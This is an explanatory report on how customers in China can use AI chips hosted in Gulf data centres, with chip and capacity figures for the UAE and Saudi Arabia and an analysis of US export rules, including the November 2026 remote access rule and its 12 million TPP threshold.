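# Chinese Access to AI Chips Hosted in the Gulf, and How Their Use Can Be Verified

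## How a chip in the Gulf can be used from China

Advanced AI chips are the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China on national security grounds. The Gulf monarchies, above all the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, have set out to buy them in large numbers and plan to build some of the biggest data centres outside the United States. A data centre earns money by selling the use of its chips over a network, so customers in China can use chips that are in the Gulf. Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, therefore have to ask who is using a chip as well as where it is.

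Someone in China can technically use a chip in the Gulf with a laptop and a paid account. Whether they are allowed to depends on who they are, whom they work for, which Gulf state hosts the chip, and when they use it, since the US rules changed in July 2026 and again in November 2026. Most of the evidence of whether anyone does this is in customer files and server logs that private companies keep to themselves. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) warned that looser export rules "may make it easier for China to access U.S. chips" through the region's data centres, but cited no instance of this happening.

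### One remote job, step by step

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does thousands of multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of what a neural network does. A large model needs more than one chip, so builders put eight in a server, or 72 in a rack for Nvidia's GB300 system, and connect the servers with a very fast internal network. The resulting cluster can work on one problem as if it were a single machine.

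In a cloud rental, a provider sells time on a cluster. The customer, or tenant, may rent whole servers and install its own software ("bare metal"), rent part of a server that the provider manages, or send requests to a model that the provider runs. The more of the software the provider runs, the more it can see of the tenant's work. The tenant's distance from the cluster hardly matters, because light in a glass fibre would cover the roughly 6,000 kilometres from Beijing to Abu Dhabi in about 30 milliseconds, and the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building. Gulf operators want distant customers. Humain, the AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, has a cluster of AMD chips serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026).

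Suppose a team in Beijing wants to adapt an existing model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make it up) and needs 512 chips for two weeks.

The team first opens an account with a cloud reseller, giving a name, an e-mail address and a means of payment. That may be enough to rent a handful of chips. But 512 chips for two weeks come to 172,032 chip-hours, or about half a million dollars at an illustrative $3 an hour, and a salesperson will want a contract for that sum. The contract specifies the legal entity, the number of chips, the dates, the price and usually some forbidden uses. At this stage, before the tenant gets a login, the provider should carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who the customer is and who owns or controls it.

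Next the team uploads its data and programs. Ten terabytes take about 22 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second line. The chips then train the model on the data, saving a copy of the unfinished model at intervals, while the team monitors progress from Beijing. When training ends, the team downloads the model. At two bytes per parameter, the file is 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to download on the same line and would fit on a portable drive. The team could also leave the model there and use the rented chips to answer its own customers' requests (inference).

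Four parties stand around this job, and each sees a different part of it.

| Step | Chip seller | Data centre owner | Cloud reseller | Host government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Nothing | Nothing | Name, payment details, internet address of the login | Nothing, unless it demands the records |
| Contract | Only its own sale of the hardware | Only its own lease to the reseller | Tenant's legal name, number of chips, dates, stated purpose | Company registers; the contract on demand |
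| Upload | Nothing | At most the volume of traffic | Source address and volume; content if the tenant leaves it readable | Addresses and volumes, through national telecom carriers |
| Computation | Usually nothing; some technical data if the operator runs the seller's monitoring software | Electricity and heat | Which chips are busy and for how long; more if it manages the software | Nothing directly |
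| Download | Nothing | At most the volume of traffic | Destination address and file size | Addresses and volumes |

The reseller usually knows the most about who is using the chips, and the seller knows the least once the hardware is delivered. Even the reseller may have a customer's name without knowing what the computation is for. A government can learn more by ordering a company to open its books, while a tenant can hide its location by routing its traffic through a third country so that the log doesn't show a Beijing address.

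Real projects divide these roles in different ways. Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt (GW) cluster outside Abu Dhabi. G42, the emirate's state-backed AI group, builds it, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies security and connectivity, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). The research group Epoch AI judges in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) that G42 likely owns the chips and that OpenAI uses them. An inspector who questioned only the owner would learn little about the workloads, the computations that tenants run. Resale makes the user even harder to identify. If the reseller in the example rents its 64 servers to a firm in Singapore, and that firm rents them to the team in Beijing, the reseller has a record of only the Singapore firm.

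### Remote access and diversion

Diversion means moving a chip to a place, owner or use that its export terms do not allow. A clear example is a trader shipping servers from Dubai to Shenzhen. Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it, so the chip itself does not move. Lawful remote access is not diversion, though it may still make officials in Washington uncomfortable.

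Export terms can also limit who may use a chip. American licences for the UAE restricted Chinese remote access. According to Just Security, those restrictions ended in July 2026, when the United States moved the UAE into the country group of its close partners and the licences ceased to apply. A Chinese tenant in an Abu Dhabi data centre could therefore have put the operator in breach of its licence in June 2026 but not in August, using the same chips. Since 19 November, the remote access rule has required licences for data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese-headquartered entities.

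An inspector who counts every chip in a building and finds none missing has good evidence that no chips were smuggled out, but almost no evidence about whether anyone in China is using them remotely.

### Four kinds of user

The phrase "Chinese researchers" causes much confusion because it covers at least four kinds of user. They differ in how the law treats them and in the traces they leave.

A company in China may rent capacity for itself, either directly or through a subsidiary in a place such as Singapore or Dubai. Both the company and its subsidiary are Chinese-headquartered entities, meaning organisations whose own headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's, are in China. The rental involves a contract and payments, so a provider that looks into ownership has evidence to examine.

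A Chinese university can use chips in the Gulf through a joint project in which a Gulf partner holds the account. The Chinese university sends code or receives guest logins, and may take home a copy of the trained model, but it never appears as a customer. Evidence of its involvement is in the collaboration agreement, the list of guest accounts and, eventually, the affiliations on a paper. Such ties were at issue in the 2023 dispute over the King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia.

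A Chinese national may work or study at a Gulf university and use its cluster as any colleague would. Employing a Chinese citizen does not make the university Chinese-headquartered. The case is harder when the person also holds a post in China or runs jobs as a favour to a former laboratory. The system administrator sees a legitimate account doing research and cannot easily tell who the work is for.

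Finally, a military or state body may act through an intermediary, such as a trading firm, a contractor or a private company with a respectable website. The first three users normally leave their identity in somebody's records, even if nobody looks. This fourth user tries to keep its identity out of those records. Every document may be in order but name the wrong party, so checking only the customer's own paperwork will not reveal the real user.

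A login from Beijing or Abu Dhabi could belong to any of the four. The employee, for example, might log in from Beijing while home for the summer.

### Chips in the Gulf in late 2026

Published figures for the computing power available to any of them mix announcements, orders, licences, deliveries and working machines. They are given variously in chips, "equivalents" of some older chip, and megawatts (MW) of electricity. The announced amounts are by far the largest.

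The firmest official figure comes from the export licences of 19 November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, or 70,000 in all. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* is ambiguous, because it approves "both companies" to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" chips, which could also mean a shared total. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported from the department's emailed statement that the limit was 35,000 "each", and Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) repeated the per-company figure the next day. The limit applies to purchases and is measured in computing power, so the number of physical chips could differ.

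The licensed chips would need a modest amount of power. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW. Just Security estimates 100 MW for 35,000 chips.

#### The UAE

In May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the US unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 GW, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The opening stage of Stargate UAE was to be 200 MW in 2026, and Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) gave the likely number of chips as 100,000. G42's licence covered about a third of that number, but Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reported that G42 now had what it needed for the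 first phase of the campus. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless other licence holders were to supply part of the hardware. That is possible, since Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales* relays a Bloomberg report of separate licences for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced a licence for G42 to import 35,000 chips. Larger figures should be treated with caution. *Nvidia in the Gulf* (Powers, 2026) says that G42 received permission that year to import 500,000 chips a year, but Just Security describes even 100,000 a year as a quantity that G42 had sought.

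Public information about deliveries is even vaguer. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that a "first batch" of chips had arrived but did not say how many (The National, 2026, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*). According to Just Security, that batch was still all G42 had received two months later, before the export rules changed. G42 has since been able to buy chips without a licence, under an arrangement that lasts until 2027 unless the company changes its structure (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*). There is no public figure for how much it has bought under this arrangement.

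Epoch AI still listed Stargate UAE as under construction on 18 November 2026 and projected that it would reach its full 1,000 MW in early 2028. In the second week of December, G42's data centre subsidiary, Khazna, announced that it had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, the testing before regular service. Khazna was also preparing to hand over a 100 MW site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026). The completion of these buildings doesn't establish how many chips are installed. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 MW online in 2026, but the construction news doesn't support a figure that high.

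The best evidence of chips already in place comes from Microsoft, which reported in its account of its $15.2 billion investment in the UAE that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there, using a mixture of A100, H100 and H200 chips. It also reported holding licences, approved in September 2025, for the equivalent of 60,400 more. One GB300 has the computing power of several A100s, which date from 2020, so the licences represent far fewer than 60,400 physical chips. Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company, is deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI*, but the expansion includes a data centre in the United States, and some of the chips may be there.

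#### Saudi Arabia

Humain's plans have grown faster than its clusters. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced plans for Humain to install several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, with a capacity of up to 500 MW, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. That November the plan increased to 600,000 GPUs over three years, some of them in the United States. Humain's release *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA* also announced a site of more than 500 MW with Elon Musk's company xAI. The licence issued that week covered 35,000 chips.

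Just Security reports that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB300, in December 2025. By September 2026 Humain had opened a cloud service on them, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among the first customers. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that more than 90 per cent of the cluster was in use and that Humain aimed for roughly 35 MW by mid-2027. By the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, 35 MW would run about 17,500 chips, so the 2026 cluster was presumably smaller.

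*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the next step is a programme of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 MW, in phases from the last quarter of 2026, with the large deployments due from mid-2027. Of this, 50 MW is for an American customer that *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) does not name. Withholding a customer's name is ordinary commercial practice, but it shows how little an outsider can learn about who will use even an announced cluster.

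Construction has lagged as well. Humain promised sites in Riyadh and Dammam, each of up to 100 MW, for the second quarter of 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026*. In September, Humain and its partner DataVolt had only begun building the first 100 MW at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was still seeking a contractor for a 100 MW facility in Riyadh in October. Hancock cites an official figure of 467 MW for the kingdom's data centre capacity in early 2026, but it covers data centres of every kind.

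Universities are harder still to count. The November 2025 approvals name neither KAUST nor the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. A university may own a cluster under a separate licence or rent from a company whose chips are already in the totals above, so adding its machines to those totals could count the same chips twice. But a few hundred chips on a campus may matter more than a gigawatt data centre when access comes through a joint project or a Chinese employee or student.

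### What the Iran war did to capacity

The war that began in February 2026 took some of the Gulf's computing capacity out of service. In early March, drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Hancock describes this as the first time military attacks had directly disrupted a major American technology company's data centres. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, reported that services from the two damaged UAE sites were still disrupted in September. None of these accounts gives the number of AI chips destroyed, and G42's and Humain's clusters are separate from the damaged sites, so the losses cannot simply be subtracted from those companies' totals.

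The effect on future plans may be larger. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed. Stan, citing a Reuters report based on six unnamed sources, describes a plan to replace the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some of them underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan. If it goes ahead, inspectors will have to visit more buildings to check the same number of chips.

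Just Security's analysts also estimated how the war affects returns on data centres in the UAE. Before the war, connecting a 100 MW data centre took about 22 months there, slightly less than in the United States. The analysts assumed a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher building costs (excluding computing equipment) and an annual war-insurance premium of 0.5 per cent of the investment. On those assumptions, returns in the UAE are likely to fall below those in the United States. Nvidia said in October that its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). As a supplier, it has good reason to say so, but the buildings completed in December suggest that work did continue.

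AWS responded to the March strikes by moving its customers' workloads to other regions. A tenant's work can leave the country quickly even though the chips stay where the importer installed them, and an export record for a machine in the UAE will not show that the job has moved.

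## Deciding whether a given use is allowed

Export law is poorly suited to remote access because it deals mainly with shipped goods. From 2009 until November 2026, American officials held that renting out a computer was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not lawfully buy.

The relevant law is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces. The EAR cover goods, software and technical know-how that leave the United States, and many foreign-made chips whose design or manufacture depends on American technology. Transferring a Taiwanese-made processor in Abu Dhabi can therefore still require BIS's permission.

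### Why renting was lawful for so long

In October 2008 a company asked whether cloud computing fell under the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity did not, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also did not count as the exporter when a foreign customer took the results home, because the customer got the main benefit of the export.

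The opinion left some duties in place. A provider that sent a customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals for using the service, was exporting them. An American provider also needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in a D:4 country. BIS also accepted that a computer could be exported from the United States with limits on who could log in to it, and that those limits still applied if the owner used the computer to sell an unregulated service. It made an exception for clouds that spread work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a user was on.

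The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the earlier reasoning to programs that customers use on a server without downloading them, and found no export of software. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before November 2026, US export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in places to which exporting the chips would have required a licence.

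### Licences for the Gulf, 2023 to mid-2026

Two licence requirements for exporting advanced AI chips took effect on 17 November 2023. Exporters now needed a licence to send the chips to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and D:4 then included the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. They also needed one if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, which include China, wherever the recipient itself was located. An exporter therefore needed a licence to sell a server containing these chips to the Dubai subsidiary of a Beijing company.

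BIS did not regulate the rental of these chips, so a Chinese company could still rent one. But BIS could restrict Chinese users by attaching conditions to each Gulf licence, much like the login terms in the 2009 opinion. It also used this method in a January 2026 rule, which required certain applicants for chip licences to list any remote users that were located in China or seven other countries, or whose ultimate parent was based in one of them (Federal Register, 2026).

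In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much more ambitious scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide and controlled the weights (the trained parameters) of some closed models. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the national quotas were 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could get up to twice that by making security commitments. The rule also made training a controlled model for a Chinese-headquartered customer a "red flag" for cloud providers.

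BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and also warned foreign cloud companies. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a foreign party that trained models for Chinese-headquartered customers could be added to the Entity List if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to the foreign parties on that list. BIS could add a company even if the company had broken no export rule.

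When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether it had also stopped enforcing the 2023 headquarters requirement for the most powerful chips, which the rule had moved into a new section of the regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, then found that BIS had not completed the notices to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). BIS issued guidance on 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the guidance confirmed that the headquarters requirement had been in force all along in every country outside the United States.

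In the guidance, BIS also told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they need not stop using chips they already had, "until further notice". It did not define the term. A Gulf operator with Chinese tenants could reasonably have read the guidance as permission to continue, which matters for the argument over the November rule.

### The UAE's change of status in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group of close partners. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported the change as a reward for an ally with a growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The exemption from chip licences covers only a short list of recipients, though news accounts tended to make it sound as if it covered the whole country.

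The text is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Exporters may send advanced AI chips without a licence only if the final recipient and "all end users" are on an approved list. The list contains:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and the agencies' contractors and grantees;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
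- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS says otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to stay on the list. Neither the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence nor Aleria is named on the list. An organisation can ask BIS to add it, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. For MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, BIS promised only to look favourably on licence applications.

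The phrase "all end users" could be read to restrict remote customers, since G42's tenants are not on the list. But the EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses an item, and a tenant who logs in from Beijing does not receive a chip. If tenants counted as end users, G42 could hardly sell cloud services even to customers in Abu Dhabi without a licence. The narrower reading, which excludes tenants, is more plausible and fits Just Security's account that the old licence limits on Chinese remote access lapsed in July.

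Under the July rule, approval does not override the licence requirements in part 744 of the EAR, which restrict particular end uses and end users. This provision became much more important in November.

### How the remote access rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its new control in part 744, as section 744.24. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the public can still comment, in this case until 19 January 2027.

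The rule requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese-headquartered entities. (The rule covers all D:5 countries and Macau, and China includes Hong Kong for this purpose.) Because the licence requirement applies to the chips, and the rule does not declare cloud rental to be an export, BIS can leave the 2009 opinion formally standing. Wiley's lawyers read the rule this way, as narrowing the old position without overturning it.

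#### Knowledge and headquarters

Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness when a company has deliberately avoided the facts. If a cloud company's website advertises to Chinese AI laboratories, a server maker that sells to it cannot protect itself by never asking who the customers are. But a seller that asks, gets a credible false answer and has no reason to doubt it probably does not have knowledge.

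The test depends on where a company is headquartered, so the Shenzhen office of a German company does not count as Chinese. A Dubai company owned by two Chinese citizens, with no parent company, is a harder case. It appears to fall outside the test because its headquarters are in Dubai, though an investigator would want to know whether that office really runs the business. However, the rule also directs data centres and exporters to check for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China, which providers would do as part of customer screening.

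The control also covers computing power provided "directly or indirectly" to, or "for", a Chinese-headquartered entity. The rule therefore still applies when the computing power is resold through a Singapore firm, as in the earlier example, although resale makes it easier for the reseller to genuinely not know who the job is for.

#### Linked data centres and later changes of use

The threshold is more than 12 million TPP, summed over the chips that Chinese-headquartered customers can access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Splitting one cloud cluster between two buildings therefore does not double a company's allowance. The plan to break up the Abu Dhabi campus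 into smaller sites would not increase the allowance either, if the sites were still linked in this way.

Sites with no such link each seem to have their own allowance. If so, a Chinese company could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of five unconnected operators. Training one large model across all five would be slow, but the company could easily run separate experiments or answer customers' requests at each site.

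An operator also cannot avoid the licence requirement by importing chips for local customers and later giving the cluster to a Chinese tenant. The EAR treat a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", and the November rule uses this concept. If a data centre begins to supply significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers after the chips have arrived, whoever makes the transfer, including the data centre's owner or operator, needs a licence at that point. This applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export.

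Under the usual *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product with only a small share of American content can be exempt from the EAR. Morrison Foerster also points out that companies cannot use that rule here, so controlled chips remain subject to the EAR even when built into a foreign server.

#### Existing services, recommender systems and licence applications

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese-headquartered customers before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. This applies to any Gulf operator that took on large Chinese tenants during the looser months after July. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which is an oddly indirect penalty. A likely reason is that the chips arrived lawfully and their use has not changed since, so BIS has no new export or transfer to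 punish, but it can still refuse the operator's next shipment.

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or videos to show somebody, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese shopping or social media company may therefore use any number of Gulf chips for recommendations. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its tenant is computing. It is unclear how to count chips when a tenant does both. If a company uses 600 H100s for recommendations and 300 for a chatbot, the chatbot's chips alone are well under the threshold, but all 900 together exceed it.

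BIS will judge licence applications case by case and has announced no presumption for or against approval. Computing power above the threshold is therefore restricted but not banned. A Chinese company that uses 5,000 chips in the Gulf in 2027 may have a licensed supplier, so no one can tell from the number of chips alone whether there is a breach, and checking requires asking to see the licence.

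### What 12 million TPP amounts to

TPP measures how fast a chip can do the multiplications and additions that make up most AI work. The formula in the export classification is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The classification uses a performance score equal to 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Many chips are faster with shorter numbers, and the score uses the length that gives the highest result. It excludes the higher speeds manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

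An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum of all the chips' TPPs, so 757 H100s have an aggregate TPP of 11.98 million, and adding one more takes the total over the threshold. The table gives the same calculation for other Nvidia chips, using Nvidia's published peak speeds.

| Chip | Best bit length | MacTOPS at that length | TPP | Most chips without passing 12 million |
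|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 8 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 757 |
| Each GPU in a GB200 system | 4 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 300 |
| Each GPU in a GB300 system | 4 | 7,500 | 60,000 | 200 |

The last row matters most in the Gulf because the November 2025 licences set quantities in GB300s. Two full GB300 racks fall below the threshold and three exceed it. If G42 installed all 35,000 GB300s it is licensed for, a Chinese-headquartered tenant could reach the threshold with 0.6 per cent of them. Under the new rule, the provider of the Beijing team's 512 chips would need no licence if they were H100s, which would total 8.1 million TPP, but would need one if they were GB300s, which would total 30.7 million.

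TPP measures processing speed, so the threshold doesn't limit how long a tenant can use the chips. A tenant could run 750 H100s for three years and stay below the threshold, but would exceed it by using 800 for a weekend. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, the largest H100 cluster allowed without a license would cost about $20 million a year, which a serious AI company could afford.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an old but useful yardstick for how much such a company could do with it. DeepSeek reported that the training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same TPP. The cluster had an aggregate TPP of 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold, and the run took about eight weeks. On 757 chips, the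 same run would take about 3,700 hours, or about five months.

Five months is a handicap for a company racing to release a model, but the company could still train one. The published chip-hours cover only the final run, not earlier experiments, so developing the model from scratch would take longer. Training methods have improved since 2024, though, so the same chip-hours would now produce a better model.

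The limit is tighter than it looks for newer chips. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic for V3 with 8-bit numbers, while the GB300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit ones. At 8 bits, 200 GB300 GPUs are only about two-thirds as fast as 757 H100s. At the same efficiency as in the original V3 run, they would need roughly seven and a half months to repeat it. A Chinese tenant could therefore get more 8-bit training capacity by renting H100s, without its provider needing a licence.

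All these figures assume one Chinese customer. If a data centre has three unrelated Chinese tenants, each using 300 H100s, each tenant has 4.7 million TPP and together they have 14.2 million. BIS describes access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another, which leaves it unclear whether to count tenants separately or together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping such customers' computing power separate from everyone else's, which suggests that the firm adds them together. A cautious operator would do the same until BIS clarifies the point.

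### The UAE after November, and its neighbours

The November rule reimposes some of the restrictions that companies on the UAE's approved list were free of in July. G42 may still import chips without a licence for its ordinary business, but because section 744.24 is in part 744, its approval does not cover large-scale service to Chinese-headquartered customers. The same applies to Microsoft and Amazon in the UAE. The reimposed restrictions do not apply below 12 million TPP, or to recommender systems of any size.

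It is less clear whether Emirati companies outside the list can receive the most powerful chips without a licence. In July BIS kept the licence requirement for them by continuing to enforce, for the UAE, the worldwide requirement that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. The November rule rescinds that worldwide requirement and, according to Morrison Foerster, replaces it with one for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The UAE has left D:4 and is not one of those five countries. Unless the amended section 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) includes the UAE by name, as the July rule did for a less powerful class of chips, an unapproved Emirati buyer may now need no licence for the most powerful ones. BIS almost certainly did not mean to exempt companies it had declined to approve, so this may be a drafting error that it will correct, or the section may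 already cover the UAE. A company should read the section itself before deciding whether a licence is needed.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar had no such change in July. They belong to group D:4, so an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to Humain, KAUST or a data centre in Doha, whoever the tenants are. The November rule exempts American-headquartered companies only in the five newly listed countries, so Microsoft, which can import chips freely into Abu Dhabi, would still need a licence in Riyadh. BIS can use each licence to limit Chinese access below 12 million TPP or forbid it.

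In December 2026 a Chinese start-up could rent 100 H100s from G42 without anyone needing a licence, but the same rental from Humain in Riyadh might break the terms on which Humain received its chips. To decide the Saudi case, an official needs the licence itself as well as the published rule.

The UAE also risks US penalties if it tolerates evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that do so and may respond with import restrictions, new licence rules or Entity List designations. Under the rule, BIS could also lower a country's status in the export control system, in which case the UAE would lose the place it gained in July.

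### The four users under the law

The table shows how the rules apply to the four kinds of Chinese user, first at an approved operator such as G42 and then in Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

| User | Approved UAE operator, August 2026 | Same operator since 19 November 2026 | Saudi Arabia or Qatar, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company or its foreign subsidiary | Could rent any amount | Operator needs a licence above 12 million TPP, except for recommender systems | Same limit, and the chip licence may be stricter |
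| Chinese university in a joint project | Could take part | Probably the same as for a company | Same, and the chip licence may be stricter |
| Chinese national working for a Gulf institution | Could use the chips | Can use them for the institution's own work | Depends on the chip licence |
| Military body behind an intermediary | Other US restrictions on weapons, military and listed users, at any size | The same restrictions, plus a licence above 12 million TPP | Same, and the chip licence may be stricter |

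The company's case is easy to decide if it rents chips. If it buys them and places them in someone else's building in Dubai, the 2023 headquarters requirement applies regardless of the threshold. A long lease of an entire cluster falls between renting and buying. If an operator orders servers specially for a Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" that tenant from the start and needed a licence even in August 2026.

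The new control probably covers Chinese universities, though its wording leaves room for doubt. BIS describes it as covering "an entity" with headquarters in China, but the summary at the head of the rule refers to "companies", and the test for parents refers to an "ultimate parent company". A university is not ordinarily called a company. However, BIS regularly puts Chinese universities on its Entity List, so it treats them as entities. Excluding them would also undermine the rule's stated aim of denying China the means to train advanced models, because a university could do the training instead. A university's lawyer could still argue the opposite, and BIS could settle the question by publishing a short answer.

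Joint projects also raise the question of whose computing it is. If a Gulf university gives a partner in Beijing guest accounts on a cluster of 1,000 H100s, the partner has direct access to 15.8 million TPP. If a scheduler, the program that allocates the chips, limits the guests to 200 at a time, their access is arguably only 3.2 million TPP. If the Gulf scientists run everything themselves and send the finished model to Beijing, the Chinese partner has no access to the chips, though BIS might contend that the computing was done "for" it. That argument would be weak for a research collaboration whose results both sides publish, and much stronger for a contract under which the Chinese side pays for the model and owns it.

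The November rule does not cover a Chinese national's work at a Gulf institution as long as the work is the institution's own, because the rule depends on where an organisation is headquartered and BIS did not include a nationality test. The EAR's separate "deemed" export rule does depend on nationality. It treats giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen as an export to that person's country, but running a program on a chip reveals neither. The November rule therefore treats a professor from Wuhan who trains a model in Abu Dhabi for an Abu Dhabi employer the same as a colleague from Lyon. If the professor runs jobs for a laboratory in Wuhan, the computing may be "for" that laboratory, in which case the threshold applies. Gulf licences can be stricter about individuals, so an institution in Riyadh or an unapproved Emirati university must check the terms of its own licence.

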